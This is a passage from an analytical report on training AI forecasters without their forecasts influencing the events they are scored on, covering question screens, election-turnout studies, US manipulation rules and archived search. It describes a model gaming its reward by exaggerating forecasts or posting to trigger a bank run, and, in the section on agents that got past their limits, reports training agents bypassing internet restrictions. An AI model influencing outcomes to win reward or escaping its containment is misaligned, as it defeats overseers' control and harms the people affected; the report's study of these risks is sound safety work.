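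The phone announcement is the hardest to rate. A few executives choose the date and write the announcement that settles the question. One rater might think the executives ignore outside forecasts and give time and motive a 0, which makes the overall risk 0 because the formula takes the lowest rating. Another might think that a published forecast of 90% would lead shops and investors to expect the phone, making the company feel obliged to announce it. This one disagreement decides whether the question stays in. The operator could run the screen several times and drop any question whose ratings vary widely.

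For the election, raters can at least consult some experiments.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasts discourage people from voting. They recruited 1,171 people for a five-round game played in two teams. Players started with $15. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved their team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast of each team's vote share and its probability of winning. The researchers set both numbers at random.

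Players voted less as the probability moved away from 50%. A probability 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, which made its effect harder to measure.

Lower turnout changes who wins only if one side loses more votes than the other. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that leading and trailing teams reacted differently, so to change the result, a forecast would have to reach more people on one side. They argue that this happened in the US in 2016, when every website with a probabilistic forecast in their comparison had a left-leaning audience.

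To estimate how large the effect might be, suppose two candidates each have a million supporters, and 60% of each group would vote, producing a tie. A forecast gives one candidate a 70% chance of winning. If it reaches 30% of her supporters and 15% of her opponent's, and lowers turnout by 3.4 points among those who see it, she loses 10,200 votes and he loses 5,100. He wins by about 0.4% of the vote. For comparison, Hillary Clinton lost Michigan in 2016 by 0.2%. The forecast would be self-defeating because it reached more of her supporters than his, a difference that a screen probably couldn't detect.

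Real voters may not behave like players in a game. In another experiment, Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 people a forecast for an invented Senate race. About 93% said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw, with only weak, exploratory evidence that more extreme forecasts lowered that share. The forecasts did affect the result people expected. Those told their candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6% of the vote, while those shown the equivalent vote share of 55% expected 56.5%.

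In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman reviews replies to a study behind that claim. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the study were underconfident. He was right on one measure, since people shown an 87% chance of victory estimated it at only about 70% on average. But they also expected a landslide, and that belief might keep them from voting.

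Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had run similar experiments and found no significant effect on voting intentions in four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13). Urminsky also argued that forecasts distort people's beliefs least in close races, where a few abstentions could matter, and most in races that are already decided. One of the *Projecting Confidence* researchers answered that a survey has little room to detect a drop when nearly everyone says they will vote, which is why their game charged people for voting. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's result was too noisy to settle anything, and concluded "I just don't know" about whether forecasts can swing an election. Westwood and colleagues say much the same about 2016 in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*.

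Evidence from real elections suggests that the effect of information about a race on turnout depends on how conclusive the information is and whether people take it in. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also cite field experiments in which news of a closer race affected turnout when delivered by telephone but not by postcard.

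The type of election probably also matters. A reply to a reader under *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) suggests that polls can affect voters in many ways in a primary, where similar candidates from the same party compete, but much less in a two-party general election. A reasonable rater could therefore give a primary a 3 for time and motive and a general election a 1, which would keep the general election in training.

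Forecasts may move markets more readily than voters. On the night of the 2018 US elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mishandled partial counts and briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50% and that US government bond yields rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Traders could see the same partial counts, so the forecast may not have been the only cause. Even so, a screen should treat a question about a market price as much riskier than one about the underlying event.

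### When one person can settle the question

Unlike an election with millions of voters, some questions can be decided by one person. PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What's Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an alleged case of a baseball pitcher rigging his pitches for gamblers. In October 2025 the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. The record used to settle a question can be just as easy to change. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War removed an unauthorised edit from its map of the fighting in Ukraine, which Polymarket was using to settle bets on the capture of a town. The edit alone doesn't prove that somebody made it to win a bet.

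These cases support the criteria about how few people control the event or the record. They are weaker evidence about the effect of forecasts, because somebody who wants to win a bet can act without one. But a forecast can make acting more profitable. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a speaker says a certain word. If a trusted forecast of 10% lowers the price to 10 cents, anyone who can get the word into the speech makes 90 cents on each contract instead of 50.

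### The US rule on contracts open to manipulation

US prediction markets already have to screen their questions for this kind of influence. Under Core Principle 3, exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may not list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". CFTC staff issued an advisory on 12 March 2026 about how this rule applies to prediction markets. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the advisory warns of higher risks in sports contracts about injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct and refereeing, and in those where one person or a small group controls the outcome. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports a similar warning about bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet a person or attend an event.

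The exchange applies the test first. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that exchanges can create new contracts without the CFTC's explicit approval, though the advisory asks them to talk to the agency before opening vulnerable markets. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* notes that the advisory creates no new obligations. An exchange earns money from the contracts it lists, so it has a reason to be lenient. A forecasting company that screens its own training questions has a similar reason, because it loses data with every question it drops.

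The CFTC proposed further rules on 10 June. According to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026), they concern a separate power to ban contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity and are against the public interest. The proposal would define some of these terms and set up a 90-day review. Sports Illustrated's *Proposed Prediction Markets Rule Change Could Impact Event Contracts* quotes a concern in the proposal that contracts on injuries could encourage people to hurt athletes.

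Later measures deal with other matters. In November the CFTC finalised rules on reporting data about event contracts, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*. On 3 December it proposed rules on marketing and customers' money, a day after the White House marked its review of the agency's prediction-market rules as "concluded", according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026).

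A training screen has to consider both whether somebody could manipulate the outcome, which Core Principle 3 covers, and whether a forecast would change how people act, which it does not. A presidential election is fairly hard to manipulate because no small group controls the votes, but a widely read forecast might still affect turnout. A bet on what a chief executive will say in a meeting may be too easy to manipulate to satisfy Core Principle 3, yet the question is harmless for training if nobody who could affect the answer reads the forecast.

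### How many questions get through

Suppose 10% of the hypothetical operator's 10,000 monthly questions are influenceable. The screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. It therefore removes 900 influenceable questions and 0.15 × 9,000 = 1,350 harmless ones, or 2,250 in all. That leaves 7,750 for training, of which 100 are influenceable.

Three-fifths of the removed questions were harmless. The operator could remove fewer harmless questions by setting a higher threshold, but then more questions that a forecast could influence would get through. These accuracy figures are invented.

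| Screen | Influenceable questions caught | Harmless questions flagged | Questions removed | Questions left | Influenceable questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 5% | 1,150 | 8,850 | 300 (3.4%) |
| Middle | 90% | 15% | 2,250 | 7,750 | 100 (1.3%) |
| Strict | 97% | 40% | 4,570 | 5,430 | 30 (0.6%) |

The results also depend on what the service forecasts. If it specialised in politics and finance and 40% of its questions were influenceable, 5,500 questions would remain after the middle screen, 400 of them influenceable. If it mostly forecast the weather and only 2% were influenceable, 8,350 would remain, 20 of them influenceable, but almost nine-tenths of the questions removed would be harmless.

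A second screen would help if it made different mistakes. With two independent screens of the middle kind, only 10 influenceable questions would pass both, but together the screens would remove about 3,490 questions. Two prompts to the same language model are unlikely to be independent, because both would lack the same information, such as the fact that a certain trade association reads the forecasts.

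### Why the remaining questions can matter

A hundred questions that forecasts could influence, among 7,750, would have little effect on training if the model couldn't tell which they were. Suppose all 100 are like the stadium vote, and the other 7,650 are about events that are also 70% likely but that nobody can influence. A model that exaggerated on every question would gain a little on the 100 and lose on the rest, so it would do best to exaggerate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

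A language model reads the questions, so if the influenceable ones that pass the screen have something in common, such as being about regional banks, it can exaggerate its forecasts on those alone. The harmless questions do nothing to discourage this. The influenceable questions that pass probably will have something in common, because a screen tends to repeat the same mistake. For example, if it underestimates how closely bank depositors follow the news, it will pass most of the bank questions.

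How quickly the model could learn this depends on the strength of the influence. In the example of the evenly balanced shares, announcing 100% improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20, and about 256 such announcements would bring the difference to two standard errors. With 100 questions remaining each month, collecting enough would take under three months if all of them were like the shares, but nearly 90 years if they were like the stadium vote, which needed 104,000 questions for a comparison. Group-relative updates may cancel part of the gain, but choosing between checkpoints by their scores would not cancel any of it.

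An operator should judge a screen mainly by whether it catches the questions that a forecast could strongly influence. Missing 10% of influenceable questions is tolerable if a forecast could only weakly influence the missed ones, but much less tolerable if they include every question about banks.

### What the model no longer learns

Most of the questions the screen removes are about politics, markets and company decisions, which are also the subjects readers ask about most. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 questions are on these subjects, including 1,800 of the 2,250 removed. Their share of the training data then falls from 30% to about 15%.

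Screening also leaves an unrepresentative set of questions. For example, a screen that removes close elections leaves only one-sided ones. If favourites win 95% of one-sided elections but only 55% of close ones, a model trained only on one-sided elections may be far too confident about close ones. If it forecast 95% for a race with a true probability of 55%, its expected Brier score would be about 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 55%. The error would probably be smaller than this because the model could infer from the polls that the race was close, but it would have had little practice in turning a narrow lead into a probability.

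#### Weighting questions by risk

The operator could give flagged questions less weight in training instead of removing them. If each counted for a fifth of a normal question, the 2,250 flagged questions would add the equivalent of 450 to the 7,750 others. This would recover some of the lost data, but influenceable questions would make up about 3.4% of the total weight, compared with 1.3% if the flagged questions were removed.

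Weighting also doesn't change what the model learns from a question it can recognise. A weight of one-fifth shrinks the reward for exaggerating on the stadium vote and the penalty for error equally, so 76.7% is still the best announcement, though the model would take longer to learn it.

The operator could do better by combining the screen with another safeguard. If it embargoed only the flagged questions, it could train on all 10,000 questions and still publish 7,750 forecasts on time. The model would still practice on politics and markets. As long as the published forecasts didn't affect the embargoed questions, only the 100 questions that the screen missed would expose the model to their influence. But readers would lose timely forecasts on the subjects they care about most. Alternatively, the operator could keep publishing forecasts on the flagged questions and use a lottery or a separate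 sealed version for those questions alone.

The operator can also rewrite some risky questions to ask for conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures separately for different levels of air pollution. The operator would still have difficulty scoring such forecasts.

### Checking the screen

The 90% and 15% in the example are assumptions. Fybish and Susnjak have published a grid that resembles a screen. It rates prediction systems as low, medium or high on how strongly their predictions change outcomes and on how serious the consequences are. Earthquake aftershocks are low on both, and credit scores are high on both. But they call the placement of a case subjective, don't report how accurate the placements are, and say practitioners still need tools to work out where a case belongs.

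An operator could begin by having two people rate the same questions, but it is easy to overestimate how well they agree. Two raters who each flagged a random 10% of the questions would agree on about 82% of all the questions by chance.

Experts could then investigate a sample of 1,000 of the 7,750 questions that passed. They would expect to find about 13 influenceable ones, with a standard error of 3.6, which implies about 100 missed questions among all 7,750, give or take 28. If they also confirmed that 900 of the flagged questions were influenceable, they could estimate that the screen catches roughly 88% to 93% of influenceable questions. However, this measures the screen against expert opinion, and the experts may also overlook how depositors or voters react.

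The only direct test is to choose by lottery which forecasts to publish, then compare the outcomes of published and withheld questions. Suppose that publishing a forecast moves an influenceable event's probability by 10 percentage points in the direction of the forecast. Of the flagged questions, 40% are influenceable, so their average shift would be four points. Detecting that at two standard errors would take about 2,100 questions, which is less than a month's supply. Among the questions that passed, the average shift would be only 0.13 points, and detecting it would take about two million questions, or more than 20 years. An experiment can therefore show that the screen finds real influence, but can't realistically show how much it misses.

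A forecasting service could test for influence more quickly by publishing deliberately wrong forecasts and seeing whether events followed them, but it would be misleading its readers. Fybish and Susnjak describe a detection method, CB-PDD, that works in roughly this way by misclassifying some cases on purpose, and they warn that this may be unethical.

Good calibration on the questions that passed the screen wouldn't show that the screen works, because forecasts can be well calibrated even when they influence the outcomes, as Perdomo shows.

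Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, in a paper quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to evaluate forecasts of them empirically. Measuring how those forecasts change the results would be harder still, because nobody can rerun an election without them. Operators will therefore have to use their judgement about whether to train on a close presidential race, and a cautious operator would leave it out.

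## Read-only tools and archived search

A screen rates questions by who might read a forecast and act on it, but a model that researches its own questions could affect an event even if nobody reads its forecast. Its searches, posts or trades might change the outcome, and a lottery or an embargo wouldn't prevent this because they hide only the forecast.

Suppose the operator seals all its forecasts about the regional bank, but the model has a social media account. One of the four samples posts that the bank is in trouble and forecasts 90%. The other three only read the news and forecast 10%, 20% and 30%. If depositors see the post and start a run, the 90% sample gets a reward of −0.01 in a group that averages −0.49, so its advantage is +0.48. The update makes both the post and the 90% forecast more likely next time, even though nobody outside has read a forecast.

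A model that researches a question has many chances to do something of this kind. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gave eight models the same search tools and questions. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, averaged 33 searches and page reads per question. At that rate, the hypothetical operator's four samples on each of 10,000 questions would generate about 1.3 million requests a month. Nearly all would be harmless, but the effect the rest could have depends on the tools.

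### Levels of access

Tool arrangements differ in how far the model's actions can reach.

| Tools | What the model can send | Who receives it | Possible direct effect on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only its answer | The operator | None |
| Frozen document archive | Searches of the operator's own copy | The operator | None, if the isolation holds |
| Filtered live search | Search terms and page addresses | Search companies and websites | Usually tiny |
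| Open web requests | Requests to any public site | Any public site | Depends on what the site does with a request |
| Accounts | Posts, trades and messages | Other people and markets | Potentially large |

The top two rows assume that the operator runs the model on its own machines. If another company hosts the model, that company receives every question and answer.

A tool for running code can also change the level of access. *AlphaBet* lets its model run Python to calculate base rates and simulate outcomes, which is harmless if the program has no network connection. With a connection, the model could make open web requests even if its search tool did not allow them.

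The filters on live search are mostly meant to keep later information from the model, and they can do that perfectly while doing little to stop its searches from influencing outcomes. Afifi and colleagues block certain sites, but their other filters inspect only what comes back, after the search terms have already been sent.

### Why reading can have effects

A tool meant to be read-only can still have side effects. By convention, fetching a web page shouldn't change anything on the server, but some websites don't follow this, and opening a link can confirm a subscription or cancel a booking. Even an ordinary visit may add to an article's view count, and a news site that promotes its most-viewed stories may then show the article to more people.

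The search provider can also see the model's requests. If the model keeps searching for signs that a particular bank will suspend withdrawals, the provider can tell that somebody is worried about the bank. With enough searches, the bank's name might appear among the provider's suggested or popular searches. This effect is weak, and probably negligible for a presidential election, but a small bank or a thinly traded share is more exposed to it.

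Several companies may see the same piece of research. The system built by Wang and colleagues sends searches to Serper, uses another service to fetch pages it can't open directly, and checks each page for later information with a model run on DeepSeek's servers. That model receives the page but not the question. The checker used by Afifi and colleagues compares search results with the question and the cutoff date, so the company hosting it receives the question too. None of this could affect the events in either study, because they were already over, but it could affect events that are still undecided.

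An operator can close this route by choosing the documents itself. A separate program copies pages on a fixed schedule, regardless of the model's queries, and the model searches only the copy. *AlphaBet* also restricts the reading tool to identifiers of articles that the model's search has returned, so the model can't enter a web address of its own.

### How archived search works

*HINDCAST*, a test Ye and colleagues built from past betting markets, uses a frozen copy of Reddit for search. The copy covers 20 forums from January 2024 to January 2026 and holds 220,943 posts and about 18.1 million comments. Ye and colleagues excluded deleted material and anything with a voting score below five or fewer than 20 words. They kept one unchanging copy of each remaining document, with its exact posting time.

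The model can search the archived posts by meaning, open a discussion, or list what a user wrote earlier. Each tool checks a document's posting time against the cutoff before returning the document. Searches also skip every month after the cutoff. The model can narrow the range of dates but can't extend it, so the operator doesn't have to trust the model to ignore later material.

News is harder to date than Reddit posts. The archive used by Wang and colleagues has about 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl, an organisation that copies the web, captured between September 2025 and the end of June 2026. It also has 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before 1 July. A news page counts as available from the day of its capture. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.8 million news articles from Common Crawl, but dates them by the publisher's own labels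 where possible.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a story on Monday and corrects it on Tuesday, and Common Crawl copies it on Wednesday. The capture rule hides the story until Wednesday, two days after it was published. A rule based on the publisher's labels might show the corrected text from Monday, a day before the correction was made.

The ranking of search results can also reveal later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan", limited to articles from before the Covid-19 pandemic, that prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, even though the institute became famous only later. Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking documents with word statistics computed only from the archive.

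Afifi and colleagues chose filtered live search instead of an archive. Their model can also retrieve older versions of Wikipedia articles, and it has up to ten turns per question. A search engine's date filter isn't enough for pages that keep changing, such as the daily list of Apple share prices described in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that five of the six search services tested had unreliable or missing date filters, returned only snippets, or were expensive, and that the sixth, Brave, still needed a second filter.

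For live questions, the operator could drop the date checks and would need only a local copy that it kept up to date.

### Agents that got past their limits

Archived search keeps a model from influencing the event it forecasts only if the model can't reach anything else. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI reported that an agent in training contacted an outside service on 20 September, though it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that the company has notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

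The incidents show that an operator can be wrong about what its tools allow. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company also said that its reward had correctly penalised the behaviour, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had already upgraded its security after an earlier attack, and that the upgrades proved insufficient. The incidents don't show that a forecaster would try to change an event, because these agents weren't forecasters rewarded for the outcomes of events. The one in September was trying to identify the author of a blog post.

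In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments with stronger containment, which the company had tested by having its strongest models attack them. A forecasting operator should likewise test its isolation instead of inferring it from the list of tools. It should also log network traffic in a system the model can't control, so that it can discard the affected questions if any traffic escapes the environment.

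### What an archive costs in accuracy

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warned in 2025 that searching a restricted archive might give much worse results than searching the web. Wang and colleagues have since measured the difference. They asked models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with no tools, with the archive, with filtered live search, and with both kinds of search. The table converts their rescaled scores back to Brier scores.

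| Model | No tools | Archive | Filtered live search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

On average, removing all tools worsens scores by about 0.03 compared with live search, while switching to an archive worsens them by about 0.007. Live search beat the archive for all eight models, but for seven of them the difference could be due to chance. Some of live search's lead may also come from later information that got past the filter. An operator that moved from live search to an archive would therefore lose little accuracy on questions like these and could still train on all 10,000 of its monthly questions.

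The loss depends on the subject. For finance and economics, the archive did about as well as live search. For technology, health and culture, it gave about half the benefit of live search or less, though the difference was statistically clear only for health. Questions on these subjects are often about whether a product, drug or film will appear on schedule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best evidence for such questions is on the websites of companies and regulators, which a news archive may not contain.

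Forecasts are sometimes more accurate when a source is missing. One question asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September, which it didn't. All eight models put the chance at 40% or lower when they had only the archive, but four raised it to between 50% and 75% with live search. At least two of those four gave more weight to a launch window circulating on social media than to a newer official statement pointing to the end of the year or later.

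The result also comes from a single date. An earlier trial used questions from March, less research per question and a partly different set of models. In that trial, the archive made two of three models slightly worse over a set of 232 questions. On 300 questions from Polymarket, the archive helped all three models tested.

Other studies also found that evidence usually helps, but they selected questions that suited their archives. In *HINDCAST*, access to Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. But Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the earlier posts strongly supported the correct answer, a choice that Wang and colleagues criticise. *Forecast-Dojo* found that research tools helped all 12 of its models, but it had dropped questions that its archive covered poorly. Afifi and colleagues don't directly compare accuracy with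 and without search.

Searching Reddit sometimes made forecasts less accurate, even on questions chosen to suit it. Many of the entertainment questions in *HINDCAST* were about whether a particular song would top the US chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted that the song would not. Models that searched found posts by excited fans and treated their enthusiasm as evidence that it would.

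### Old news, storage and permission

How much an out-of-date archive harms forecasts depends on whether anything has happened since its last update. In *Forecast-Dojo*, forecasts improved by an average of 0.071 between dates with the most new evidence and 0.007 between dates with the least. These figures, like *AlphaBet*'s scores, cover questions with several possible answers. For questions that take a month to resolve, an archive updated every night should lose little. For FutureWorld's questions about the next day, missing an evening's news could matter a good deal.

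In one example from Afifi and colleagues, a single article raised a trained model's estimate from 8% to 75%. The model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Its early searches returned old material, the filter blocked two pages, and the model put the chance at 8%. It raised its estimate after finding an April article about negotiations already under way, then submitted 20% after reading more closely that the talks went through intermediaries. The meeting didn't take place, so 8% would have scored better, but the model made that estimate without knowing about the talks.

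Storage is a minor expense. If a news page averages 5,000 characters, 20 million pages take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A typical search of the whole archive in *HINDCAST* takes less than a second on one graphics processor.

Getting permission to use the documents is a bigger obstacle for a business. Ye and colleagues restrict their Reddit archive to non-commercial research and release document identifiers instead of the posts. Wang and colleagues also plan to release lists that others can use to rebuild their archive. A company selling forecasts would have to negotiate its own licences or do without some publishers' documents.

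### Separating the search from the reward

The operator may be able to keep most of the benefit of research without rewarding the model for its searches. To test how much a trained model gains from finding its own evidence, *AlphaBet* saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and gave each set to models without tools. The trained model scored 0.765 with no articles, 0.642 with the articles found before training and 0.628 with those found after (lower is better). About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from evidence that an untrained model could find.

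The operator could have a frozen model do the searching for all four samples, as in Mantic's arrangement, and train only the model that turns the evidence into a probability. Training would then not make any search more likely. If the frozen model used the live web, its requests might still affect an event, but they would be the same for every sample, so training couldn't favour one sample over another because of them.

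The drawback of supplying evidence in advance is that the model gets no practice at research. *AlphaBet* also trained the same untrained model by OpenForecaster's method, which does this. When this version later had to do its own research, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and scored worse (0.765 against 0.731). On another set of questions it improved on the untrained model, from 0.612 to 0.583, though by less than the models that had practised searching. An operator that trains a model on supplied evidence would do better to also supply the evidence for the model's published forecasts.

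## Ways a forecast can still affect its score after these safeguards

People's reactions to forecasts could still distort training even if an operator sealed its forecasts, froze the version it publishes and gave its model only an archive to search. Most of the safeguards protect one model's forecast on one question. Other services' forecasts, forecasts on related questions and the actions of the operator's own staff after they read a sealed file also affect outcomes.

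Nobody appears to have measured these remaining channels in a working forecasting service, so most of the evidence comes from theory.

| Channel | Safeguards that leave it open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another service forecasts the same event | Private training stream, lottery, embargo | Derived |
| A near-identical version publishes | Checkpoint separation | Derived, with a parallel in medical risk scores |
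| Staff read sealed forecasts | Private training stream, lottery, embargo, checkpoint separation | Derived |
| A published forecast affects a linked question | Lottery, embargo | Derived |
| A forecast affects the label | Any, if the judge or the market sees a forecast | Derived |
| Published forecasts enter later training text | Any that allows publication | Demonstrated for other text about AI, conjectured for forecasts |
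| The model starts to use its influence after release | All six, to different degrees | Conjectured |
| Forecasters coordinate without communicating | Lottery with independent draws | Conjectured |

### Other forecasters on the same question

Suppose a second service covers the same 10,000 questions a month as the hypothetical operator, and each withholds its forecasts on a random 5%. If they choose those questions independently, both withhold forecasts on only 0.25% of the questions, or 25 a month. The other service still publishes forecasts on 475 of the 500 questions where the operator withholds its own. Collecting 2,100 questions with no forecast published by either service would take seven years.

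In the outbreak example, a published forecast of 60% halved the chance of an outbreak to 30%. If the other service publishes 60%, the operator's best withheld forecast is therefore 30%. The operator's model is learning from outcomes affected by the other service's forecast, although the operator believes that no forecast has affected them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a hidden question to a second oracle because of a version of this problem. The first oracle should forecast what happens if nobody reads either answer. But if it predicts that people will consult the second oracle, its best answer allows for their reaction. Suppose that when the operator withholds its forecast, the health authority half the time asks another service, which forecasts 60%. The chance of an outbreak then averages 45%, so the operator's model learns to forecast 45%. The operator can't fully prevent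 this by forbidding its own staff to ask elsewhere, because it can't forbid its customers to do so.

Forecasters from two companies can also affect each other's training. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each train a forecaster on hidden answers and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each forecaster ignores its own effect on prices but accounts for the other's. If publishing one forecaster's answer would make it wrong, the other corrects for this, and the corrections can stop only at a self-consistent forecast, one that stays correct when published. Training two forecasters this way can therefore have the same effect as repeatedly retraining a published model.

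For the outbreak, this would lead both services to forecast 40%, which is arguably an improvement. The bank in the newspaper example is more worrying, because 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-consistent forecasts there. Both services could settle on 90%, and each one's withheld forecast would then score well because the other's published forecast had started a run on the bank.

Asking a model to forecast a world in which it doesn't exist wouldn't solve this. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would still want an answer and build or consult another forecaster.

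A better remedy is for the services to use the same random draw to decide which forecasts to withhold. This idea comes up in the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, where a commenter attributes the problem to forecasters not coordinating their random numbers. The services would agree on a list of events and seal their forecasts, and an independent body would then publish a random number that determines which 5% they both withhold. The operator would again have 500 questions a month on which neither service had published a forecast.

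No participating service would give readers a forecast on those 500 questions, so a service that broke the agreement would get all of those readers. Prediction markets and newspaper columnists wouldn't join. Rubi and Johannes note that it is hard to say what counts as an oracle, since trading programs and ordinary people also make self-fulfilling predictions. But the operator only needs to worry about forecasters that tend to make the same mistakes as the model in training. A columnist whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's is part of the world the model has to forecast.

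### Near-identical versions

With checkpoint separation, the published version is a forecaster of exactly that kind, because it usually agrees with the sealed version in training.

Suppose a certain type of bank has a 20% chance of suspending withdrawals, but both versions give 60%. If the influence *k* is 0.5, publishing 60% raises the chance to 40%. The sealed version is now wrong by 20 percentage points instead of 40, and its penalty for the error falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Whenever the two versions agree, influence multiplies the error by 1 − *k* and the penalty for it by (1 − *k*)², so that penalty disappears when *k* is 1.

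The sealed version didn't cause the extra suspensions, but its score improves as if the model had forecast better. An operator who saw only the scores and outcomes couldn't distinguish better forecasting from the published forecast's effect on the outcomes. The same problem arose with Scotland's hospital-admission scores. With *k* = 0.03, however, the penalty falls by only about 6%, so this problem matters mainly where forecasts strongly affect outcomes.

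The operator could publish forecasts from a model built on a different base model and trained on different questions. Its mistakes would be less likely to match those of the sealed version. They might still match fairly often, because most language models learn from much the same text. Readers would also get forecasts from a model that might not be the operator's best.

The operator could also publish no forecast for a random 5% of questions and compare their outcomes with the rest. In the bank example, 20% of the banks without published forecasts would suspend withdrawals, compared with 40% of the others. With 16 unpublished forecasts of this type, the difference would equal two standard errors. With *k* = 0.03, the difference would be only 1.2 percentage points, and the operator would need to withhold about 4,400 forecasts to reach the same threshold.

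Dropping every question on which the versions agree would be a mistake, because whether a question stayed in the training data would then depend on the forecast. The model would also train mostly on questions that confused one version or the other.

### Readers inside the company

Sealed forecasts must also stay hidden from the operator's own staff, but people who run training systems have ordinary reasons to look at them. An engineer may open a batch to find out why rewards have suddenly dropped. A finance manager may hear that the model gives the bank the company uses a 60% chance of suspending withdrawals, and move $50 million of the bank's $500 million in deposits elsewhere. Staff can also learn about forecasts without opening a file, for example from a chart that shows the average forecast for regional banks rising from 3% to 12%.

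The Federal Reserve's accidental release of its staff projections shows that sealed forecasts can leak. There seems to be no public case of an insider changing an outcome that was used to train a model.

The operator could record who opens each file and discard any question whose forecast somebody read too early. A model that makes wild forecasts would then escape the penalty for many of them, because engineers are more likely to open a startling forecast than a dull one.

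It would be safer to choose the questions for inspection at random before the model answers. Staff could read the forecasts on 100 questions a month, and the operator would leave all 100 out of training whatever the forecasts were, losing 1% of the data. Engineers could do their other checks on questions that have already resolved. They would also have to make sure that the 100 inspected questions aren't related to any used in training, since staff may be able to infer a good deal about one forecast from reading another.

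### Linked questions

Customers tend to want withheld forecasts, and Rubi and Johannes expect people to ask a withheld question again in different words. The forecast for the reworded question may be published. If there are two questions about each event and the operator decides at random, separately for each, whether to withhold the forecast, 95% of withheld forecasts will have a published counterpart about the same event. The share is the same with two independent services.

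A joint draw for related questions would prevent this, and a language model could group them. But a bank's suspension of withdrawals is also related to the regional share index, a government guarantee of deposits and the central bank's next decision, so it isn't clear where the group should end.

Large groups increase the time needed to collect enough data, because outcomes within a group tend to be correlated. If the 10,000 monthly questions form 1,000 groups of 10, a 5% draw withholds 50 groups, which gives 500 scored questions. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, those 500 provide about as much information as 135 independent questions. Collecting the equivalent of 2,100 independent questions would then take almost 16 months, instead of the 4.2 months it would take if outcomes were uncorrelated.

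An embargo has a similar weakness, because a forecast that has been unsealed can hint at a later one that is still sealed. Suppose the operator unseals the model's forecast of October inflation in mid-November, before the November forecast is unsealed. Readers see that the model expected high inflation in October and guess that it expects the same for November. If they are right and shops raise prices in response, the November forecast gets a better score.

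This doesn't raise the October answer's score, because the operator has already scored it. But the same parameters produced both answers. If a model tends to forecast high inflation, publishing one high forecast helps the next one come true, and the update then strengthens that tendency. Some of Krueger and colleagues' toy learners came to favour cooperation in a similar way.

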